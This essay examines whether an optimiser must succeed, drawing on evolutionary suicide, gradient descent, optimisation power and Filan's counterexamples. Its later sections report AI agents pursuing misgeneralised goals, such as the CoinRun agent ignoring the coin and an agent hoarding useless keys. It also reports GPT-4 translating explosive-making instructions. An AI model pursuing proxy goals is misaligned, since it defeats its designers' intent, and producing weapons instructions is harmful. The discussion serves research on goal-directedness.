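In practice, nobody faces every objective function equally often. Good solutions may tend to cluster, and it then makes sense to search near those already found. Wolpert and Macready accept this, but add that someone has to know the pattern and choose a method that suits it. Many algorithms work well because people have spent years fitting them to the problems they care about.

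The theorem therefore doesn't show that all methods are equally good for real problems. But no method does unusually well on average across every objective function, so anyone who defines an optimiser as a method that does unusually well on average would have to specify which environments to average over.

### Evolving to extinction

In some mathematical models, natural selection drives a population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Natural selection has no programmer or written objective, but in a mathematical model biologists can say exactly what it increases.

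*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) describes a population of consumers that live on a resource species. Members of the resource species benefit from having others around, so the species can't sustain itself once it becomes too sparse. With the paper's parameter values, the resource settles at a density of 1 if there are no consumers, and dies out if its density falls below 0.125.

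Consumers differ in harvesting intensity, which is how hard they exploit the resource. In the simplest version of the model, the consumers' growth rate is

e × s × N − m,

where s is the harvesting intensity, N is the density of the resource, e is how efficiently consumers turn food into offspring, and m is their death rate. Whatever the density of the resource, a consumer with a higher s leaves more offspring than one with a lower s. Mutants that harvest harder therefore always spread, and harvesting intensity keeps rising.

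As harvesting intensity (s) rises, the average density of the resource falls. Consumers just replace themselves when that density is m/(e × s). With e = 0.9 and m = 0.1, this is 0.74 at an intensity of 0.15 and 0.50 at 0.2234, by which point the consumer and resource populations rise and fall in large cycles. Above an intensity of about 0.2238, a swing takes the resource too low to recover, so it dies out and the consumers starve.

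Biologists already knew that selection could do this when there is no single quantity that it always increases. Parvinen and Dieckmann show that it can also happen when there is such a quantity. In this version of the model, selection maximises harvesting intensity in a strict sense, since a consumer with a higher intensity can always displace one with a lower intensity. Their explanation is that the most efficient consumer may be too efficient.

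It is doubtful whether this counts as counterproductive optimisation. Selection succeeds as measured by harvesting intensity right up to the extinction. It fails completely to preserve the population, but nothing in the model selects for that. Anyone who says that evolution was optimising for survival and failed has supplied the objective themselves. The evidence from nature is also thin. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in a variety of ecological models, but few researchers have looked for it in real populations.

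### Three programs with the same scores

Gradient descent is a clearer case because we know which function it is supposed to lower. It can also provide real counterparts to the mistaken planner, the saboteur and the jammed machine.

Gradient descent with a step size of 2.5 corresponds to the mistaken planner. It subtracts 2.5 times the slope from x, which would lower f if the slope stayed the same over the whole step. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 corresponds to the saboteur. It adds half the slope to x and so moves away from the lowest point. The jammed machine corresponds to a program that multiplies x by −1.5 at every step without using any information about the function.

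On x²/2, all three multiply the function by 2.25 at every step. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell them apart. They come apart if we give them the flatter bowl x²/4 instead:

| Program | x²/2 is multiplied by | x²/4 is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent, step size 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| Fixed multiplication by −1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

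Only gradient descent now lowers the function. It would also have worked on the original bowl with a step size of 1, whereas gradient ascent raises the function at any step size. A programmer could work this out from the three update rules without running them. Gradient descent is an optimisation algorithm by design, and it remains one even during a run that worsens its objective.

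## The view that an optimiser must reach unusually good outcomes

One reason to require success is that results are easier to check than aims when a system has no update rule we can read. Anyone who reads gradient descent's update rule can see what the method is for, even during a run that raises the function it should lower. People, companies and species have no rule we can read, and what people say about their aims is often untrue. But an observer who knows which outcomes were possible, and how an objective ranks them, can work out how well a system did without guessing what it intended.

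Another reason for the view is that optimisation matters because of what it brings about. Yudkowsky observes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Plays, bridges and hearts would almost never arise by chance, so it's useful to have a word for whatever produces them. *Defining optimization* gives a practical version of this reason, that powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimise their surroundings. A system that always failed at what it attempted would be less of a threat, though it could still do harm, as the sparrow campaign did.

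Success also makes a system predictable. LessWrong's reference page on optimisation, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes optimisation as a viewpoint people take on a process when they can easily predict its outcome by supposing that something forced it towards a target. Someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move, but can predict that he will win. But to predict where a ball will roll on a rugged mountain, it's better to follow the slope under it than to assume that it will take a quick route to the bottom, because it will probably get stuck in a pit.

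If Carlsen usually lost, assuming that he would win would not help us predict anything, however hard he thought. But the same page adds that an optimisation process reaches improbable outcomes by searching for plans that it predicts will lead to them, and that an agent's preferences are how it ranks the outcomes it expects. A man who starts a war to improve the world, and makes it worse, has searched for a plan and has such preferences. On this account, he seems to prefer a better world but fail to optimise for it.

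*Optimizer*, a page by Dovetail, is more explicit. It classes agents as optimisers "assuming they are successful", and allows for the possibility that something may stop being an optimiser when its surroundings change. A thermostat connected to a heater would be an optimiser of the room's temperature. If an electrician mistakenly wired it to an air conditioner, so that it cooled the room whenever the room was too cold, it would no longer be an optimiser, although nothing inside it had changed.

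### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky turns his comparison with a random draw into a measure called optimisation power. For impressive results, the share of outcomes at least as good is absurdly small, so he takes its logarithm and reverses the sign:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Optimisation can be measured in bits, with each extra bit halving the share of random outcomes at least as good as the one reached. If only one random outcome in a million would be as good, the result has 19.9 bits.

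The table below gives the calculation for the eight policies of the running example. The last column uses the reversed objective, so the worst outcome counts as the best.

| Outcome reached | Share at least as good | Bits for the objective | Bits for its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| Fourth best (doing nothing) | 4/8 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
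| Fifth best | 5/8 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Sixth best | 6/8 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Seventh best | 7/8 | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

The mistaken planner, the saboteur and the jammed machine all belong in the bottom row, with 0 bits for the objective and 3 bits for its reverse. These scores describe the saboteur fairly, but they imply that the planner was pursuing the opposite of its actual goal and that the machine was optimising when it was only broken.

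The scale also has no negative numbers. A system scores 0 bits when it does as badly as possible. Doing nothing scores 1 bit, and a system that picked its policy at random would average about 1.09, so 0 bits does not mean "no optimisation".

Yudkowsky adds two conditions to the number of bits, because one can always imagine a mind that wanted whatever happened. Any exact sequence of 30 coin flips, for example, has 30 bits for a mind that wanted that sequence. The first condition is that referring to a target must make what happens shorter to describe, even counting the words needed to describe the target. The second is that there must be no better description that avoids the target. If a coin always comes up heads, we can describe it that way without attributing a goal to it.

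These conditions rule out the jammed machine as an optimiser, because "it always takes this policy" is a simpler explanation than any that refers to its aims. But they don't distinguish the planner from the saboteur. Both compare eight policies and choose one, and for an observer who has seen only that choice, "it wants the worst outcome" is the simpler explanation of either.

He also permits measuring a plan instead of an outcome, by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. This allows for bad luck. If a surgeon chooses an operation that saves 95% of patients and her patient dies, her plan still scores well. But the score depends on the plan's real consequences, which whoever does the measuring has to know. The mistaken planner's policy was certain to lead to the worst outcome, so her plan scores as low as the outcome did. A definition that requires success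 in this revised sense still excludes her, because she was led wrong by a false belief rather than bad luck.

A reader raised a different problem with using bits as evidence that an optimiser is at work. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would reach at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit result is evidence that none was there, even though only one random draw in 1,024 would do at least as well. To judge whether an optimiser was at work, we need to know how likely the result would be with an optimiser as well as without one.

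### Systems that keep returning to a target

A single result may be a fluke, so in *The ground of optimization* Flint looks at what a system tends to do. For him, an optimising system keeps moving towards its target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the program's current estimate while it is running, the next steps will correct the damage. Another is a team of people building a house. If a visitor knocks down some walls, the builders put them up again. Billiard balls bouncing around a table also come to rest eventually, but Flint does not count them, because if someone moves one, they come to rest somewhere else.

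The basin can be narrower than it looks. Flint says his program reaches the square root of 2 from any starting number. With his step size of 0.001, it does so from any start between 0 and 15. But from −1 it settles on the negative root, and from 30 it overshoots to about −78, then to about 1,800, and never settles. So by his definition, whether gradient descent forms an optimising system depends on where it starts as well as on the step size and the function.

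Flint's definition handles the three systems that took the worst policy better than a count of bits does. If someone blocks that policy, only the saboteur is sure to keep heading for bad outcomes. The planner won't keep getting some of the worst outcomes if her mistakes are unrelated to one another.

Some people's mistakes do follow a pattern, though. Suppose a gardener wants a green lawn and thinks brown patches show a lack of fertiliser, when the fertiliser is scorching the grass. Whenever she sees a brown patch, she adds more. The lawn ends up dead whatever state it starts in. If a neighbour lays fresh turf, a few spots turn brown, she treats them, and the new turf soon dies too.

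The gardener and her lawn together meet Flint's definition, with a dead lawn as the target. Her diligence is why the system is so robust, since a lazier gardener would have let the new turf live. Working harder for a green lawn therefore makes the system fit the definition better.

Flint could accept this. His definition applies to whole systems, and he thinks it's often a mistake to ask which part is doing the optimising. He also sets aside whether optimisation needs an intention, so he isn't committed to saying that the gardener wants a dead lawn. But then his target set doesn't show what she is optimising for.

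Chantiel's *A new definition of "optimizer"* (2021) makes a similar objection with the example of a starving animal in a place without food. Whatever its starting weight, the animal gets thinner until it has almost no fat left. By Flint's definition, it would be optimising for thinness even while it desperately looks for food. Chantiel also gives the examples of bread in an unattended toaster, which ends up toasted or burnt however one arranges it, and a rocket set to burn all its fuel, which ends up with none.

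Some people are willing to count the toaster as an optimiser. *Defining optimization* says that Dovetail's researchers tend to accept that anything which settles into a stable state is an optimiser, and to add that agents are the more interesting kind. This makes the definition broad, which may be inconvenient but isn't absurd. It is harder to accept that the definition assigns the starving animal an aim opposite to the one that explains why it walks about, digs and sniffs.

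### What the result is compared with

Measures of success also depend on the baseline. A random draw from all possible outcomes is easy to work with when there are eight, but in most real cases someone has to decide what counts as one outcome and how likely each is. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we treat all conceivable states of the world as equally likely, having a taco scores the same number of bits in both places.

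Using a default distribution fixes this, because tacos are rarer in deserts by default. But the commenter thinks finding the right default is most of the problem. To know how unlikely a taco is in a desert, we already have to know how hard it is to get one there, which is roughly what we were trying to measure.

She also describes someone with two buttons, one that gives the person everything she has ever wanted and one that gives her a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort and skill, yet pressing the first scores vastly more bits of optimisation power. This shows that optimisation power measures what a system gets, and a fortunate position can contribute as much to that as good choices do. People who require success may accept this if they are interested in which systems change the world, but it is more of a problem for anyone who wants to credit the system itself for the outcome.

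Another commenter worries that the default depends on what an observer knows. Someone who knew everything would never be surprised by a good result, so for that person nothing would be an optimiser. Altair replies that we should ask how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, which even someone who knows that there is one can answer.

A simpler default is whatever happens if the system does nothing. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes a reference agent that takes a null action. One can then ask how much better or worse other agents do than this one.

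In the running example, doing nothing is certain to give the fourth-best outcome. If we count bits against this default, any of the three better outcomes scores infinitely many bits, because the default had no chance of matching it. The fourth-best outcome and the four below it all score 0, because the default was certain to do at least as well. Someone who makes things as bad as possible therefore gets the same score as someone who does nothing. We need a measure that can fall below zero to record that a plan was counterproductive.

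### Negative optimisation

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel look for a measure that uses utilities to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. An example from their second post on the subject shows why that matters. Three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the outcome with utility 3, while another gives an even chance of 0 or 4.

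| | Expected utility | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | – |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3.00 | 0.58 bits |
| Best or worst, with even chances | 2.00 | 0.79 bits |

The gamble is counterproductive because it lowers expected utility below the default. Yudkowsky's measure still gives it more bits than the action that improves on the default, because the measure adds bits for the chance of the best outcome but cannot subtract any for the chance of the worst.

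Their first attempt at a repair measures every utility from the worst outcome upwards, then calculates what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. They reject it because adding a terrible but impossible outcome to the list changes the score. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the same achievement scores 1.58 bits.

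In the second post they start from the properties that a good measure ought to have:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should make only small changes to the measure.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should make no difference.
- Adding the same number to every utility should make no difference either.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was should score zero.
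- An action with a higher expected utility should score higher.
- The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- The measure should be "interesting and not weird", which they leave informal.

Multiplying or adding shouldn't matter because the usual theory of utility doesn't fix a unit or a zero point, just as 0°C and 32°F are the same temperature. Together, the two requirements about expected utility make optimisation negative below the default.

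They then prove that the first six properties determine the score except for its unit. If a gamble's score is an average over its results, each result must have its own score. These scores must rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do, so they must be the utilities themselves, possibly stretched and shifted. Since the default must score zero, the size of the shift is fixed.

So any measure with the first six properties is just expected utility, measured from the default in some unit. This would make "optimisation" a new name for something economists already measure. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this moderately strong evidence that the seven properties can't all hold together. It isn't a complete proof, because the unit may depend on the default and the utilities in some subtle way, and nobody has defined "interesting".

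MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prefer to give up the averaging. Scott Garrabrant suggested measuring how much an action disturbs the default probabilities, and giving credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good, so that wasted effort earns no credit. For actions that make things worse, they subtract the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to where it started. They measure disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

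If a patient has a 50% chance of recovery without treatment, a drug that raises the chance to 75% scores about +0.21 bits on this measure, and one that lowers it to 25% scores about −0.19 bits.

To apply these measures to the running example, we assign the eight outcomes utilities from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), so doing nothing has a utility of 5.

| Measure | Best policy | Doing nothing | Worst policy |
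|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, compared with a random outcome | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bits, compared with doing nothing | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Change in utility from doing nothing | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| Disturbance measure | Infinite | 0 | −1.22 |

The last figure, 1.22, is log₂(7/3). It comes from the smallest change that undoes the damage, which is to replace the certain worst outcome with a gamble that has a 3/7 chance of the worst outcome and a 4/7 chance of the best. The gamble's average utility is 5, the same as doing nothing.

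Both of the lower rows use a minus sign to mark the worst policy as counterproductive, which ordinary bits can't do. But the sign is the same for the planner, the saboteur and the machine. It shows only that things got worse, so we need some other way to tell whether anything was trying to make them better.

One reader of the second post doubted that optimisation should follow expected utility at all. To maximise his income, he could take a menial job, or he could rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. Even if the job pays more, it doesn't follow that the robbery took less optimisation, since it may well have been much harder to pull off. The reply was that we may only want to give credit for useful optimisation. That view again requires success, because even a brilliantly executed plan gets no credit if it achieves nothing the planner wanted.

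### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

We can imagine removing a system's influence by supposing that it does nothing or that it is deleted. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan returns to definitions that use deletion, on which a system is optimising for a goal if and only if the goal would be less well achieved with the system deleted or scrambled. He has argued that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimisation.

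If a bottle of water had no cap, or a cap with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. The cap makes a great difference to whether the water stays in, so by this definition it is optimising for keeping the water in. Filan thinks this is plainly wrong, since a cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to do this.

Filan acknowledges that Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions would exclude the cap. He is uneasy about relying on it, because some systems optimise badly in complicated ways that anyone with their source code could predict, and he thinks these should still count as optimisers. So he adds a more complex example, his liver. Without it, he would die and earn nothing. If the rest of his body stays the same, it's hard to imagine anything else a liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet nobody would say his liver is optimising his bank balance.

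Flint answers both examples in *The ground of optimization*. The capped bottle isn't an optimising system because the water just stays where it is, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. The man with the liver, together with the economy he works in, is an optimising system that tends towards a high bank balance. But Flint declines to say whether the liver is the optimiser in that system, and compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

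Another proposed repair is that the cap and the liver are products of optimisers, and that the deletion test detects this. Engineers designed the cap to keep water in, but nothing designed the liver to make money. Filan replies that the test would also connect the Earth's crust with an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer of them without the crust.

The cap and the liver show that making a large difference isn't enough for being an optimiser. Someone who holds the success requirement can accept this and add further conditions. Filan's Go player is a bigger problem for the requirement, because he is an optimiser who doesn't meet it. Filan adapted the case from an argument about moral responsibility. In that argument, a woman decides to shoot a man and does. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot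 if she had decided against it. The chip never activates, so she seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

Shin Jinseo, waiting to take over from the Go player, has the same role as the chip. Suppose the player has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 95% chance in his place. Deleting the player would raise his side's chances by 35 percentage points, so by the definition the player isn't optimising to win, however carefully he chooses his moves.

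A reader replied that if the player cared only about his side winning, then playing on instead of letting Shin take over was a failure of optimisation, but if he wanted to win by himself, it was not. But the player doesn't know that Shin is there, and the reader concedes that the approach he favours has difficulty with agents who are mistaken.

A defender of the success requirement can more easily reply by going back to comparing results with a random draw. By that baseline the player does well if he wins. Filan thinks that Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker. So the Go player is a counterexample to a definition based on deletion, but not to other versions of the success requirement. Changing the baseline doesn't help with the mistaken planner, who does badly against every baseline.

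### Failing more often than chance

People who think an optimiser must succeed can still describe systematic failure. In *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky calls a state "anti-optimized" if it is so much worse than average that a random change would probably improve it. For example, someone standing in a pit of lava would do better to run in a random direction than to stay put.

His main example is a combination lock with four steps and 20 numbers, which makes 160,000 combinations. A lockpicker tries 0-0-0-0, which fails, and then keeps trying it forever. Within 160,000 attempts, he would have a 63% chance of opening the lock by guessing at random, and would be certain to open it if he worked through the combinations in order.

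We can tell that random guesses would be better than repeating 0-0-0-0 only because we know that the combination stays the same. If it changed every second, 0-0-0-0 would be as good a guess as any. Yudkowsky argues more generally that someone who knows why a method does worse than random can usually use that knowledge to build one that does better. Here it's enough to avoid repeating a combination that has failed.

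This suggests that an observer can learn a good deal from consistent failure. Suppose a system makes ten unrelated choices, each from eight policies, and picks the worst policy every time. The chance of doing this by luck is 1 in 8¹⁰, or about one in a billion. On Yudkowsky's measure, that is 30 bits of optimisation for the reversed objective, and an observer could reasonably suspect sabotage.

The ten choices do have to be unrelated, because repeating one mistake can also produce far more failures than luck would explain. The lockpicker fails that often because he makes the same mistake every time, but nothing about him is working to keep the lock shut.

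Even with unrelated choices, the failures may not be deliberate. Suppose a planner makes ten choices, each among eight policies, and before each one gets an accurate report ranking the policies from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). She thinks 8 is the best, so she picks the worst policy every time. Her record is too consistent to be luck, and it depends on the reports' accurate information about all eighty policies. Someone who wanted the worst outcome would have used that information in the same way. If a colleague tells her that 1 is the best, she will pick the best policy every time, using the same reports and method.

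## The view that a failing optimiser succeeds at an instrumental goal

The planner who thinks that 8 is the best rank gets the worst outcome all ten times. But she sets out to pick the policy ranked 8 each time, and always does. Someone choosing at random would almost never pick it all ten times. So if picking the policy ranked 8 is one of her goals, she easily meets the success requirement.

Chantiel considered a reply of this kind before dropping the requirement. When a plan backfires, we can usually still say that the person was optimising for an instrumental goal, which they wrongly expected to lead to what they cared about. The man who starts a war to improve the world may well win the war. Since other people are doing their best to stop him, winning scores highly against almost any baseline. On this view he is a good optimiser, but he optimised for victory rather than for a better world.

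A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* treats Filan's Go player in much the same way. Although he keeps a stronger player out of the game, he may be putting a lot of optimisation into another goal, such as "winning by yourself" or having fun. If we delete him, he can't win by himself, so he passes even the deletion test for that goal. The commenter calls this approach "goal relativism", which roughly means that a system optimises relative to particular goals and can do well at one while failing at another.

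### Intentional under some description

The philosopher Donald Davidson gives a reason to expect that there will always be some such goal. In "Agency", a 1971 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he asks what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to him. If a man spills his coffee because someone jiggles his hand, the spilling isn't his action. If he empties the cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, then spilling the coffee is his action, even though he didn't do it intentionally, because he intentionally spilled what was in the cup and that was the same act.

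Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an act if he did it intentionally under some description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers agree that action and intention are linked in this way.

Even a mistake involves doing something intentionally. A person cannot get a sum wrong on purpose, but must have been calculating to get it wrong at all. An officer who sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it to be the *Tirpitz*, has intentionally fired at the ship in front of him. We can describe a single act by any of its effects, whether or not the person intended them. For example, a man who flicks a switch to light a room may also alert a prowler without meaning to. So if a plan that backfires is an action at all, the person did at least one thing they meant to do.

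This is not enough to defend the success requirement, because Davidson is explaining what makes something an action, and people can act without doing anything unusually well. In another of his examples, an officer presses a button to call for a cup of tea, and the button fires the torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer succeeds in pressing the button, but almost anyone in his position would have succeeded too.

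### Goals that nothing can fail at

If we may describe a system as pursuing any goal we like, every system succeeds at some goal. The extreme case is the objective that Hubinger and colleagues allow a bottle cap, which is to behave just as it does. A bottle cap fully achieves this objective in every situation, and a brick or the jammed machine would do equally well by its own version. The commenter on the Go example raises the same problem, that we could describe anyone as optimising very hard for doing exactly what he is doing.

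MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show how easy it is to slide towards goals like this. They measure goal-directedness by how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it optimises some utility function than by guessing at random. In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

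They then prove that if a decision affects a final result only through some intermediate result, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. An agent aiming at something next week, for example, must also be aiming at something tomorrow.

This supports the instrumental-goal reply, because by this measure a nearer goal never fits a system's behaviour worse than the distant one it leads to. But we can keep choosing nearer goals until we reach the system's own actions, and the measure gives no reason to stop earlier. At that point, any system that doesn't act at random gets the highest possible score.

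MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to avoid this problem. We can exclude a system's own actions from what its goals can be about, or we can penalise complicated utility functions. The commenter prefers something like the second, and would require goals to be simple in a background language, such as the language of human concepts.

Requiring the goal to be simple works well against goals invented to fit complicated behaviour. A list of every order a general gave during a long war would fill many volumes, so "give exactly these orders" is a much more complicated goal than "win the war". The requirement works less well for systems that don't do much. "Stay where you are" is a short goal, and a bottle cap achieves it. "Always take this policy" is also short, so the jammed machine meets the requirement too. Excluding goals about the machine's own actions doesn't help, because we can then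 say that it aims at the worst outcome. To exclude the machine, we would have to add Yudkowsky's condition that there is no better description of the system that doesn't mention a goal.

Simplicity doesn't help with the woman whose button secretly destroys paintings either. "Destroy paintings" is as simple a goal as "create paintings", and it fits the results better. "Press the button" is simpler than both, and she succeeds at it every time, but it leaves out why she presses it.

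*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by looking inside the system. If so, the triviality can't be removed completely. But that would be a problem for any definition of an optimiser that mentions goals, including those that don't require success.

### Changing the subject

Even when the instrumental goal is sensible, it may not be the goal we asked about. If we ask whether the man who started the war was optimising for a better world, the reply that he was optimising for victory doesn't answer the question.

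This may not matter to a programmer who only wants to know whether a controller has become an optimiser of any kind. It matters more if we want to predict what a system will do next. For example, two rulers may fight equally hard for the same victory, one to free a country and the other to keep it, but they will behave very differently once they have won.

Calling victory an instrumental goal also assumes part of what is in dispute. Victory was instrumental only because he wanted it for the sake of something else, so anyone who gives this reply already accepts that he had a final goal and failed to reach it.

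A defender of this view could answer that wanting is different from optimising, and that the man who chose the war wanted a better world but optimised for victory. This answer is consistent. But if he compared several plans by how much he expected each to improve the world, and chose the war on that basis, then he used his final goal to select the plan. Saying that he optimised only for victory leaves this out.

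### When nothing works

Chantiel had a different doubt, that some optimisers might fail at everything they attempt. In practice, one can usually find some instrumental goal that the optimiser achieved. Even where the prison visits improved neither attitudes nor behaviour, for example, the organisers did get the teenagers into the prison.

Davidson thinks the retreat ends at what he calls primitive actions, which we don't do by doing something else. He takes these to be bodily movements, in a generous sense that includes standing still and mental acts such as deciding. Suppose a pilot pulls back on the stick after the control cables have snapped. The plane doesn't respond, but she has succeeded in pulling the stick. If she is also paralysed and doesn't know it, she has succeeded only in deciding to pull it. We can call this a success, but it's hard to see how she could have failed at it.

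Similarly, a defender could correctly say that diverging gradient descent still succeeds at taking steps that start out downhill, which gradient ascent doesn't do. But the program that blindly multiplies x by −1.5 also succeeds at this, because its steps start out towards the bottom of the bowl. So this instrumental goal doesn't distinguish a badly tuned optimiser from a program that isn't optimising anything.

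### Dropping the means

Still, some systems do pursue the instrumental goal for its own sake. One sign of this is that the system would keep pursuing it after learning that it no longer serves the further goal.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formalise a related idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop watering them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed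 anyway.

The approach builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

By this test, the doctors in the heart-drug trial were optimising for survival, because they stopped using the drugs when they learned that the drugs caused deaths, even though the drugs still suppressed extra heartbeats. The Go player's case depends on what he would do if someone told him who was standing behind him. If he would give up his seat, he wanted his side to win. If he would rather keep playing, the commenter is right that "winning by yourself" or having fun better describes his goal.

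The test is more reliable when a system drops the means than when it keeps them. Someone who can't sleep may know that checking the clock keeps her awake and still go on checking it. It doesn't follow that she wants to check it for its own sake.

A change in behaviour can also mislead. Ward and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling for help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The test implies that GPT-4 gave the first answer in order to get the user an ambulance, which is plausible. But GPT-4 also translated some instructions for making an explosive, and refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive use of the test implies that it had translated them in order to teach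 him. More likely, the extra sentence drew GPT-4's attention to what the instructions were for.

Ward and colleagues prove that one can infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour alone if it always does the best thing possible, however its surroundings change. The mistaken planner doesn't, because if someone changed what her policies lead to without her knowing, she would carry on as before. So the test has to be what a system would do if it learned that the means had stopped working.

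### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent in a video game behaved very differently from the doctors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

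When Ward and colleagues applied their test to this agent, it kept heading for the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents given more varied training, with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, went on to collect the coin wherever it was.

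It is right to describe the original agent as optimising for the nearer goal of reaching the end. The programmers thought of reaching the end as a means to the coin, but the agent kept going there when the coin was somewhere else. It would be wrong to describe the doctors in the same way, because they gave up the means to their goal.

The instrumental-goal reply faces a dilemma. If a system would drop the means when it didn't serve the final goal, then the final goal guided the system, and the system failed at it. If the system would keep the means for its own sake, then the means was not merely instrumental, and the system succeeded at what it was pursuing. The reply can show that a failing system was optimising for something, but not that a system must succeed at the goal that guides it.

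It can also be hard to say exactly what the nearer goal is. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, or just going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it was going right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and those values did not noticeably change when a coin was visible.

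Counting coins would have been a poor way to find this out. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

One reason for caution is that the doctors could read the results of the trial, while the agent had only the picture on the screen and was no longer learning. It may not have recognised a coin in an unfamiliar place. The 2023 experiment also included an agent trained by a different method. This agent kept learning in the new levels, without receiving any rewards there, and turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end.

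Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments comes closer to showing an agent pursue a means that is no longer useful. The agent collected keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had.

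Training can produce such agents because it rarely includes cases where pursuing the means fails to achieve the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse looking for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and the mouse can score at most 1 in each, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may therefore produce such a mouse.

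They propose to keep choosing mazes in which the mouse's score falls furthest short of what it could have been. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that this works if the training comes close enough to its ideal. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than ordinary training, but some agents still learned the wrong goal.

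Further training doesn't necessarily remove a goal an agent has already learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then trained them again, usually on a different one. When the agents were then given pairs of objects to choose between, their choices were fairly consistent, and they still tended to favour the colours and shapes of their first target, even when the second stage had not rewarded those features. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, and the first target was usually absent from the second stage, so they had little chance to learn that reaching it no longer earned a reward.

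## The view that success counts under expected or normal conditions

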